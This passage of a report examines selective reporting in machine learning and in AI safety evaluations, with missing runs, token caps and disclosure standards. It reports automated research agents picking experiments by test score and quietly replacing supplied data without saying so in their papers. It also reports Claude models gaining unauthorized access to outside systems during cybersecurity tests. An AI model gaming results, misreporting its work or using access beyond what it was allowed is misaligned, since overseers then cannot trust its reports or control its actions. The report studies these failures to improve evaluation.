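Win rates averaged 78% overall and were lower in papers with more data sets and more competing methods. These two counts and the number of new methods in each paper together explained 33% of the variation in win rates.

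The win rate falls partly because it is harder to beat eight competitors than three. If a new method and its *b* competitors were all equally good, the new method would come first on 1 / (*b* + 1) of the data sets, or 28% with 2.6 competitors and 11% with 7.7. The actual rates are far higher. New methods may be better than their competitors, and researchers publish those that are. Ebiele and colleagues also counted wins in a way that raised the rates. If a paper reported several configurations, they used the one with the highest win rate, and if it proposed several methods, they counted a win by any of them.

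The high win rates are consistent with researchers leaving out unfavourable data sets, but they would also appear if researchers published only their good ideas. Good ideas are especially likely in this sample because Ebiele and colleagues compiled it by hand from influential papers.

Their paper also works through an example of what an omission could do. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues tested a new method on eight data sets, including nci9, a difficult one about nine kinds of cancer. The method's accuracy was 58.33% on nci9 and averaged 83.95% over all eight. Without nci9 the average would have been 87.61%, an increase of 3.66 points. The error formula gives the same figure, (1/8) × (87.61 − 58.33) = 3.66. Leaving out the three hardest data sets would have raised the average by 8.66 points. It would also have hidden the fact that an older method did better on nci9, with 60%. Yuan and colleagues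 reported the nci9 result, but only four of the 28 studies used that data set, and readers of the other 24 can't know whether the researchers tried it.

Only six of the 28 studies reported how well a model did with all the columns, the obvious test of whether feature selection was worth doing. The comparison takes little compute and needs no new method, so a limited budget doesn't easily explain why most studies left it out. But the omission alone doesn't show whether researchers never ran the comparison or ran it and disliked the result.

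### A second round of selection on leaderboards

Some results disappear after publication because the people who compile leaderboards copy only the best score from each paper. Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) measured this by recording every result from 43 machine learning papers in a collection called *METALEAD*. They recorded 3,568 results. An earlier collection of best results from the same papers contained 295, or about 8% of the total.

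Of the 3,568 results, 1,919 belonged to competing methods and 840 to variations of the proposed methods. Anyone who studies a field through best-result tables misses most of the published evidence about how much a method's score depends on its settings. The collection includes only results that appeared in the papers, so it can't show what researchers ran and left out.

### Evidence that cuts the other way

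Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) tested whether researchers published the cost of an AI method only when it suited them, and found no such selective reporting. For *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, they collected 2,507 comparisons between methods from 268 scientific papers. Performance figures were available for 86.6% of the comparisons, but cost figures, such as running times, were available for only 45.3%.

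Manso and colleagues examined the 1,122 comparisons in which a neural network replaced a statistical method or a scientific simulation. Cost figures were not significantly more often available when the network outperformed the method it replaced (*p* = 0.814).

This is evidence against only a narrow suspicion. The test relates missing cost figures to performance, but the more obvious reason to hide a cost is that it is high. The other tables allow a rough check of that. Networks were usually cheaper than simulations, and cost figures were available for 137 of those 297 comparisons (46%). Networks were usually more expensive than statistical methods, and cost figures were available for 298 of those 825 comparisons (36%). If the comparisons were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 400 times. The pattern fits selective reporting, but it also has an innocent explanation,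 since researchers often replace a simulation purely for speed and so naturally measure it.

The 1,122 comparisons also don't reflect independent decisions, because they come from at most 268 papers and whoever writes a paper usually decides once whether to include running times. The data excluded papers that gave no indication of running time, even in words.

The same collection gives a better reason to doubt that researchers withhold every bad result. In about a third of the 1,122 published comparisons, the neural network did not outperform the older method, and in 19% it also cost more. Many of these results may come from papers whose authors had no stake in the network, which would make them easier to publish.

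### Why a public table cannot reveal the bias

Economists have a standard method for estimating how much selection distorts a set of results. The Heckman model, named after the economist James Heckman, has one equation for the score and another for whether the score becomes known. Under the model, the average of the reported scores is

average reported score = true average + *ρ* × *σ* × *λ*.

Here *σ* is the spread of the scores, and *λ* grows as a smaller share of scores is reported. The correlation *ρ* measures how strongly unrecorded factors that raise a score also make researchers more likely to report it. If *ρ* is zero, there is no bias. If half of all scores are reported, *λ* is about 0.8. With a spread of 5 points and a correlation of 0.5, the reported average is then 0.5 × 5 × 0.8 = 2 points too high.

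Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried this on tables from Papers with Code, a public collection of results from machine learning papers. For each kind of task, he took the eight data sets that papers reported most often and estimated *ρ* from which cells had scores. In 8 of 13 attempts the estimate reached the limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the calculation had failed. The other estimates differed even in sign. One pair of image recognition data sets gave 0.87, which would mean that researchers favour their good results, while machine translation gave −0.90, which would mean the opposite.

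The model needs a variable that affects whether researchers report a score but not the score itself, and the tables contain none. Howe tested the model on artificial data with a true correlation of 0.9. It estimated 0.90 and removed almost all of the bias when the data included such a variable, but estimated 0.14 and left most of the bias when they didn't. Howe suggests that conference page limits or data set release dates might work, since both influence which results fit into a paper.

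His failed estimates don't show how much selection there is in benchmark tables. Nobody can currently work out the size or even the direction of the bias from the tables alone.

### Automated research systems

AI systems that plan experiments, run them and write the paper can log every step, so some research now leaves a record of its unpublished results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used such records to test two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Among other things, they examined whether the systems choose which experiment to report by looking at test scores.

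Researchers normally choose between models using a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, and use the test set only once, at the end. Choosing between models by their test scores makes the winner's score too high, just as reporting the best of several tuning trials does.

Luo and colleagues had the systems carry out 20 research projects on classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, a task invented so that the language models could not have seen it in training. From each project's log they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then made a copy with the test scores reversed, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and vice versa. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same experiments in both versions.

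Each system chose ten times for each project, or 200 times per version. The table shows how often it picked each experiment.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
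| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores influenced both systems' choices. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst experiment in the original version, but chose it almost half the time when that experiment had the best test score. Agent Laboratory still favored the experiment with the best training and validation scores, but chose it much less often. The 200 choices come from repeating the same 20 projects ten times, so they provide less evidence than 200 separate projects would, but the shifts are too large for that to matter much.

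Such a choice inflates a reported score more when the test set is smaller. The best of five equally good models with independent errors scores, on average, about 1.16 standard errors too high. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, that is about 0.5 points with the 10,000 test examples in this experiment and about 2 points with 500. A system that tries hundreds of experiments has many more chances to get a high score by luck. The experiment measured which result a system would pick and did not check whether the finished paper mentioned the others.

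### Undisclosed changes of data

Some of the papers these systems wrote left out the planned result and reported a different one in its place. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the correct answers in the test data at random, so that no method could be expected to score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97.48% in a fourth. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it made up, rather than cheating by reading the test answers, and the papers did not always say so. Agent Laboratory also replaced the supplied data in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

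The AI Scientist v2 also tended to pick easy benchmarks. When Luo and colleagues asked it to choose four of 20 benchmarks and gave it the best previous score on each, 47.1% of its choices were from the easiest group, compared with 18.0% without the scores. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four on the list, whichever they were. Neither system seemed to choose between two equally valid metrics based on which gave the better result. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions mentioned first.

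These findings come from two systems that used 2025 language models, and other systems may behave differently. The systems' design is partly the cause, since the step that picked the best experiment had access to test scores. A developer could withhold those scores until the system has chosen.

### Detecting selection from a paper or from its log

Luo and colleagues also tested how much logs and code help an auditor. They gave a language model 200 projects and asked it to identify the half whose results had been selected by test score. Its accuracy was 53.5% with only the finished paper, little better than guessing, and 70% when it also had the log and code. The share of problem projects it detected rose from 32% to 67%, while its false alarm rate barely changed, from 25% to 27%.

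Even with the full record, this auditor would be unreliable on its own. If 100 of 1,000 projects had the problem, the auditor would flag 67 of them and 243 of the other 900, so only about one in five flags would be correct. A person would still have to read each flagged project's log to see which experiments the paper had left out.

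## How missing runs mislead a safety evaluation

Many safety evaluations are meant to show that a model cannot carry out a dangerous task, such as breaking into a company's network, or that it rarely misbehaves, for instance by deceiving its users. A score near zero is the reassuring result in these tests, whereas most benchmarks measure things that developers want a model to do well. A rule for handling missing runs that is strict in an ordinary benchmark can therefore be lenient in a safety evaluation.

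One rule for handling missing runs is to score every crash as zero, as if the model had failed the task. When researchers compare methods, this penalizes the method that crashed. If the evaluation tests for a dangerous ability, the rule can make the model look safer than it is, but never more dangerous.

Failed runs can also make a model look safer on tests where a high score is meant to indicate safety. Suppose researchers send a model harmful requests and count every reply without harmful content as safe. An empty reply from a crashed server then counts as safe too.

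### Two hundred attempts and no successes

Suppose researchers plan 200 attempts at a dangerous task. The model fails 170 of them, and the other 30 end in errors. The measured success rate is zero, but a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts on average would usually also have no successes in 170. Researchers therefore calculate a 95% upper limit, which is the highest true success rate that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes.

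If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*.

The approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

| Treatment of the 30 errors | Calculation | Result |
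|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 3 / 200 | Upper limit of 1.5% |
| Exclude them | 3 / 170 | Upper limit of 1.8% |
| Assume all would have succeeded | 30 / 200 | Success rate of 15% |

The errors can matter even though the first two results are close together, because each result depends on an assumption about the lost attempts. Counting the errors as failures assumes that none of those attempts would have succeeded, and excluding them assumes that they would have succeeded as rarely as the others. If both assumptions are wrong, the true rate could be up to ten times the first limit. Even three successes among the 30 lost attempts would have produced a measured rate of 1.5% and an upper limit of about 3.8%.

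More attempts don't solve this. With 20,000 attempts, no successes and the same 15% lost to errors, the first rule gives an upper limit of 0.015%, while the worst case is still 15%.

The rule of three also assumes independent attempts. If the researchers made ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, and a model that fails a task once nearly always fails it again, they have closer to 20 independent observations than 200. The upper limit for tasks of this kind is then about 14%, even if no run crashed.

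### Why the lost attempts may matter most

When no completed attempt succeeded, the lost attempts can't have had a lower success rate. Excluding them therefore either has no effect on the measured rate or makes it too low. The underestimate is larger if errors tend to interrupt attempts that were on track to succeed.

Technical failures may be more likely to remove a successful attempt at a hard task than an attempt that fails early. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares how long tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens that any AI agent needed to solve them. It covers 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software engineering tasks. In both groups, a task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though with a lot of variation. Successful attempts at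 the most demanding tasks are therefore long, and a long attempt is more likely to reach a time limit, fill its container's memory or meet a network fault. An attempt in which the model gives up after five minutes is much more likely to finish.

But long attempts often would have failed even if they had finished. Agents can use the most resources on tasks they never solve, and Anthropic found that most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that crashed under its tightest memory limit would have failed anyway. The 15% in the example is therefore a worst case, not an estimate. Researchers who keep logs can narrow the range by checking how far each lost attempt had got.

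Records can also go missing after a run has finished, as happened when Anthropic searched its own tests for misbehaviour. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access.

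That search missed some relevant transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company found them in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. They contained a fourth known incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A larger sample of the kinds of transcripts already searched would not have revealed it.

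Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, though it still depends on the filter and on Claude's ability to recognize misconduct by Claude models.

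### Refusals, timeouts and exhausted allowances

The example has so far treated the 170 completed attempts as 170 fair tries. Suppose the logs give this breakdown of all 200:

| How the attempt ended | Attempts | Evidence about the model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, or the model gave up | 120 | It tried and failed |
| Refusal | 10 | It was unwilling, and might have been able |
| Token allowance used up | 40 | It needed more tokens, if it could succeed at all |
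| Timeout | 20 | It needed more time, if it could succeed at all |
| Infrastructure error | 10 | None |

Only 120 attempts now count as cases where the model tried and failed with resources to spare. For those, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.5% on the success rate. The outcome of the other 80 is unknown.

A refusal is a valid result if the evaluation measures what an ordinary user can get from the released model. It is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a determined user may reword the request or, if the weights are public, retrain the model to comply. Cybersecurity evaluations therefore normally run without the safeguards that released models have, as Anthropic notes.

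Runs that time out or exhaust their allowance are right-censored, like the solver runs that hit their time limit. One remedy is to repeat them, as AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) did. The study limited each model response to 90 minutes and reran every attempt that reached the limit, so no timeouts remain in its data. Rerunning favours attempts with shorter responses, so the results will be slightly biased if attempts with very long responses succeed unusually often or unusually rarely.

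### How a small token allowance hides an ability

Rerunning an attempt that ran out of tokens helps only if the researchers also raise the token limit. AISI's cybersecurity suite, for example, consists of capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find hidden text. About 8% of the tasks were never solved with fewer than 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million.

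The contrast is sharper on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, no model completed it with an allowance of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who made 200 attempts with 2.5 million tokens each would presumably have seen no successes and reported an upper limit of 1.5% on the success rate. That limit would be correct for attempts of that length but would not apply to longer ones. The evaluator could have made one attempt with 30 million tokens for the price of 12 short ones.

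AISI summarizes a model's ability by its 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models on the cybersecurity tasks, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from the higher token limit, so the trend in time horizons over the past year's releases was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A low token limit therefore understates both each model's ability and the progress between models.

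The smaller figure was AISI's own standard setting. In its work on time horizons, AISI acknowledges that the cap of 2.5 million tokens "artificially lowers success rates". It kept the cap because without it the latest models solve so many of the tasks that their time horizons cannot be calculated. The cap is reasonable for comparing models with one another, but results obtained under it are a poor basis for concluding that a model is safe. The longer estimates are also uncertain because they depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

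Larger allowances don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and compared each benchmark's usual allowance with a larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual allowance (tokens) | Larger allowance (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
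| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The small gains on the two programming benchmarks partly reflect allowances that were already generous.

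To check whether an allowance is large enough, McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising when the tokens run out:

growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2.

The growth rate is the number of percentage points a model's score gains per tenfold increase in tokens, and a rate below 1 is treated as weak growth. If a model solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million, its growth rate is 3 / log₁₀(50/25), or about 10 points. All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still above the threshold at 50 million tokens, so their measured scores are lower limits on what the models can do.

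This check fails in the case that matters most for safety, when a model has no successes at the cap. Such a model also had none at half the cap, so its measured growth is zero whether or not more tokens would help. Partial credit makes the check more useful. McFadyen and colleagues scored The Last Ones by the share of its 32 steps that a model completed, and three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not, and the researchers suspect that it had reached the limit of its ability. Evidence that a model stays stuck at an early step despite a large token allowance is more reassuring than a record of no completed attacks.

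Another allowance is the number of answers a model may submit. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and counted an attempt as successful if any answer was correct. Compared with counting only the first answer, this raised scores by 6 to 17 points, with the smallest gain on FrontierMath and the largest on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated tries are realistic for someone attacking a computer, who can usually see whether each one worked, but less so for a medical question, where the user may be unable to tell which answer is right.

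### Gaps that developers and testers disclose

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published with the model to describe its tests, includes a statement from METR (2026) on how well the model could do AI research. METR discloses that it had access to the model for ten business days and ran only a small number of its own evaluations. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit the statement, and METR approved the final version.

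An evaluation can also lack tasks that nobody has built yet. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the earlier Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. It could not find one and concluded that it would need more hard tasks. Without a measured limit, METR relied on several kinds of evidence to judge that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread detailed instructions and make poor choices in open-ended research, and the results seemed consistent with the general trend.

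Some evaluations cover only an earlier version of a model. Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Claude Mythos Preview at different times, and AISI's first published evaluation used the older one. The newer version became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Anyone who relied on the first evaluation would have underestimated the newer version, even if every planned run had finished. Similarly, METR found in June that Mythos 5 generally did better than Mythos Preview, but it had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement.

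McFadyen and colleagues include a table showing that they tested only 45 of the 84 possible combinations of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Mythos Preview, the newest model, has results only on the two cybersecurity benchmarks, so readers can see from the table that the study's findings about mathematics and medicine don't include it.

### What the public could not see in Anthropic's risk report

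Safety claims are harder for readers to judge when a company withholds evidence it has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. It covers models that existed by mid-July, including an internal one, Model 2, that the public could not test. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave METR a fuller one.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, that the risk from misaligned models was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the strength of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

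The fuller version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Omitting them would therefore have given readers of the public version too favourable a view of the monitoring, whatever Anthropic's reason for withholding them.

The reviewers judged the risk low mainly because the models' abilities seemed limited, which also makes the capability tests more important. If small allowances or lost runs made those tests underestimate the models, that reason would be weaker. Anthropic's report lists as a related limitation that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

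Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they could not check for runs that the report left out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers report that they changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments.

METR had seen withheld material before, in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. The version METR received included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one (METR, 2026).

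By November METR had much wider access, but it could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been removed, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

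Even with that table, readers can't check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions. This matters because METR says much of the withheld evidence has several plausible interpretations. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

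## What a safety evaluation should disclose about its gaps

In its November assessment, METR told readers what kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. Readers of a safety evaluation also need to know how many attempts produced no score, what went wrong, and which models or settings the evaluators left out. Existing reporting rules cover parts of this, and the most specific ones come from medicine.

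### What existing rules require

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a guideline for reporting randomized trials. The current version, the *CONSORT 2025 statement* by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, has a 30-item checklist and a diagram of how participants move through a trial. Two of its contributors, Chan and Hróbjartsson, also worked on the Danish audit of trial protocols.

The flow diagram in CONSORT (2025) begins with how many people the researchers assessed for the trial, how many they excluded, and why. It then has a branch for each treatment group, showing how many people the researchers assigned to the treatment, how many received it, how many dropped out before the main outcome, and how many the analysis covered. The researchers must give reasons next to each kind of loss.

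The CONSORT checklist requires trial reports to give, for each group, "losses and exclusions after randomisation, together with reasons" (item 22b). Reports must also state why the trial ended or was stopped (item 23b) and how the analysis handled missing data (item 21c). The accompanying *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* explains that this detail is needed because participants excluded after assignment are "unlikely to be representative of all participants in the study".

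In an AI evaluation, attempts would take the place of the participants in a clinical trial. Researchers can repeat a lost attempt, which they can't do with a lost patient, so an AI report also has to count repeats, such as those that replaced interrupted runs in Accelerate Bench.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. Under the checklist's guidelines on computing resources, researchers should disclose whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper". A researcher can comply by stating that the whole project took twice as many GPU hours as the reported runs. Readers then know that some work went unreported, but not which conditions it covered or how they turned out.

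STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemical and biological ones. It covers which model versions the developer tested, how the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, how many runs they did and how uncertain the results are. Readers also need to know how many runs the testers planned, so they can see whether any are missing.

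The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) invited comments until March 31. The guidance is voluntary, mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, and includes a section on analysing and reporting results. It was still a draft in July, when a group of nine countries and the European Union cited that version in its own guidance.

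*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. It recommends that outside evaluators record "which settings were tried, which were discarded, and the rationale" for their final choice. They should also keep full logs and label each run as debugging, development or final test. When they find a problem, they should document it and consider whether to repeat the affected part.

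These instructions mostly concern the evaluator's own records, so an evaluator could follow them and still publish a results table with no count of failed runs. Tests of AI agents are the most exposed to infrastructure errors, but the guidance leaves them to other documents. The Network does say that many of the guidance's practices apply to agent tests.

In November 2026, NIST opened comments on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, about studies that measure how much AI improves people's performance at a task. "SI", for super intelligence, is the US administration's term for AI. The CONSORT diagram can be used almost unchanged for uplift studies that randomly assign people to work with or without AI.

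The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is broader. According to the Network, its Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is correct for the conditions tested and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. A success rate that is too low because promising attempts crashed would not be internally valid, so developers arguably have to deal with missing runs even where no rule mentions them. But a requirement this general doesn't specify which counts they should report.

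The rules also differ in their force and their readers.

| Rule | Force | Main readers of the resulting report |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT | Voluntary, but journals can require it | Journal editors, reviewers and readers |
| NeurIPS checklist | Required, but researchers may answer "no" with a reason | Reviewers, then readers of the paper |
| STREAM | Voluntary | Readers of developers' model reports |
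| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Organizations that buy, use or test AI systems |
| The Network's guidance | Voluntary | Clients of outside evaluators, including governments |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies choose whether to sign | The EU's AI Office, with at most a summary for the public |

Adopting a rule doesn't guarantee that researchers follow it. The COMPare audit found misreporting in most of the trials it checked, even though the journals had endorsed reporting standards. The audit checked outcomes, not lost participants, so it is only indirect evidence about the flow diagram.

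Detailed reporting is uncommon where no rule requires it. In their review, Pawel and colleagues found 111 simulation studies that mentioned missing results. Of these, 50 gave the frequency for each method and condition, and 19 gave no numbers. Researchers often know more than they report, and Wünsch and colleagues note that published code frequently contains commands for catching errors even when the paper never mentions a failure.

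### A minimal disclosure

Combining these rules with the advice of Pawel and colleagues gives a short list of what readers need. It is a synthesis, not an existing standard:

- the number of attempts planned, started and completed for each model and group of tasks, with repeats counted separately
- the number of lost attempts by cause
- the models and settings that the evaluators considered but did not test
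- when the evaluators decided on each exclusion, and which results they had already seen
- the rule for handling lost attempts, and the reason for choosing it
- the result if every lost attempt had gone the worst way for the report's conclusion

The counts follow CONSORT's diagram, broken down by method and condition as Pawel and colleagues recommend. If space is short, the details can go in a supplement. Researchers should also report when nothing is missing, for example by entering a zero in the table or stating that "all methods always converged without errors", to show that they checked.

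Pawel and colleagues sort the causes of missing results by stage: generating the data, running the method, or calculating its performance. In an agent test, the matching stages are preparing the task, making the attempt and grading it. The stage often determines the remedy. If the grading code failed, the evaluators can regrade the saved output, but if the container never started, they have to repair it and make a new attempt.

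The rule for handling missing results can change which model ranks first. Pawel and colleagues advise researchers to consider choosing the rule before the study begins, and to show how the results change under other defensible rules.

The worst case depends on what the report claims. If it concludes that a model can't carry out an attack, the worst case is that every lost attempt would have succeeded. If it concludes that a safeguard blocks harmful requests, the worst case is that every lost request would have got through.

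### An invented evaluation of two models

Suppose an evaluator tests models P and Q on 40 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. The developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 15% of attempts. The evaluator commits in advance to reporting the success rate on completed attempts and the lowest and highest rates possible if the unfinished attempts had all failed or all succeeded.

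| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts planned | 400 | 400 |
| Attempts started | 400 | 370 |
| Attempts completed and graded | 390 | 300 |
| Successes | 32 | 18 |
| Lost: never started, budget spent | 0 | 30 |
| Lost: infrastructure error | 6 | 25 |
| Lost: token allowance used up | 2 | 35 |
| Lost: refusal | 0 | 6 |
| Lost: grading code failed | 2 | 4 |
| Success rate on completed attempts | 8.2% | 6.0% |
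| Lowest possible rate | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Highest possible rate | 10.5% | 29.5% |

A report that gave only the success rates would make Q look safer. The full table shows that P is below the 15% threshold whatever happened in its ten lost attempts, while Q might be above it.

Readers can work out how badly the lost attempts would have to go to change the conclusion:

extra successes needed = threshold × attempts planned − successes observed.

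To reach the 15% threshold, Q would need 0.15 × 400 − 18 = 42 successes among its 100 lost attempts. That is a rate of 42%, seven times its rate on completed attempts. The lost attempts could have had a higher success rate than the completed ones, because 35 of them were still in progress when they ran out of tokens and might have succeeded with a larger allowance. If all 35 had succeeded and the other 65 had succeeded at the usual 6%, Q's overall rate would be about 14.2%, just under the threshold.

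The evaluator could therefore learn most by repeating those 35 attempts with more tokens. Even a rate of 14.2% would be too close to the threshold to be reassuring, because the possible range accounts only for uncertainty from the missing attempts. Another 400 attempts could give a different rate by chance, especially since ten attempts at the same task are not independent.

The rest of the disclosure concerns decisions.

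| Decision | When | Results already seen | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out model R, a version of Q retrained for hacking | Before the first run | None | Not ready in time |
| Limit each attempt to 50 million tokens | Before the first run | None | Cost |
| Drop a second harness for Q | After practice runs | Scores on eight separate practice tasks | Solved fewer tasks |
| Stop testing Q after 370 attempts | During the final test | Results of those attempts | Budget spent |

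The decision to stop testing Q needs the closest look, because the evaluator already knew how Q was doing. The 30 missing attempts should resemble the others if the tasks were in random order and the money ran out, but they may differ if the evaluator could have paid for them and stopped because the result so far was good enough. CONSORT's question about why a trial stopped addresses the same problem.

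The evaluator was right to drop the second harness because it was the weaker one, and a test for dangerous abilities should use the harness with which the model performs best. Dropping the stronger one would have made Q look safer than it is. The greater worry in a safety evaluation is therefore that researchers kept a low-scoring setting, whereas readers of ordinary comparisons worry that they kept only the highest-scoring ones.

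Leaving out model R doesn't affect the figures for P and Q, and nobody can calculate how R would have done. R's entry shows that the evaluation does not cover an attacker who can retrain Q.

### Cost, secrets and private testing

Most of the counts take little effort if the test software logs every attempt, though evaluators with small budgets may object to the extra work. A full breakdown can be long. The simulation study by Carter and colleagues, which Pawel and colleagues consider one of the best reported, needed a four-page table in its supplement for the failure rates of seven methods in 432 settings.

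Finding the cause of each loss takes more work, because someone has to read the logs. The evaluator can use the worst-case calculation to decide which losses to investigate. P's ten lost attempts can't change the conclusion, so the evaluator can leave them unexplained and spend the time on Q's losses.

The Network doesn't say which practices evaluators should put first when they can't follow them all. There is a good case for starting with the count of planned attempts, because evaluators can't reconstruct a plan that nobody wrote down, while they can still investigate the causes of gaps later from saved logs.

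A detailed disclosure might also help attackers or competitors. If a report states that a model had almost completed a network attack when it ran out of tokens, an attacker learns that more tokens may be enough. A list of untested models could reveal a company's unannounced products.

Totals by broad cause reveal much less than task names, transcripts and descriptions of unreleased models. Evaluators could publish the totals and the worst-case range, and file those details confidentially with an auditor, who would confirm that the published totals match the file.

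Readers would then have to trust the auditor, as they have to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic removed. But counting lost attempts leaves less room for interpretation than much of that evidence did. Two competent auditors working from the same log should get nearly the same number. Classifying the causes of the losses takes more judgement, as does deciding whether an excluded model was relevant.

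Developers also need to experiment in private. They try many prompts, harnesses and model versions before a final test, and some scores come from broken setups and would mislead readers if published. The proposal to publish the score of every variant tested on Arena raises the same difficulty.

The Network recommends a procedure that would separate experiments from reported results. Evaluators divide the tasks into three groups with no overlap: a few for exploration, typically 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final test. They don't look at the last group until they have finished adjusting. A developer could keep its scores on the first two groups private and report only how many settings it tried and why it chose the final one, but it would have to report every attempt on the last group.

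This works poorly for small sets of tasks. With 40 tasks, only 8 to 12 would remain for the final test. If a model failed ten independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on its success rate would be

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%,

compared with about 7% if it failed all 40. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of each group usually matters more. Evaluators looking for rare but dangerous successes would need either more tasks or a smaller share for adjustment.

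### Keeping the disclosure honest

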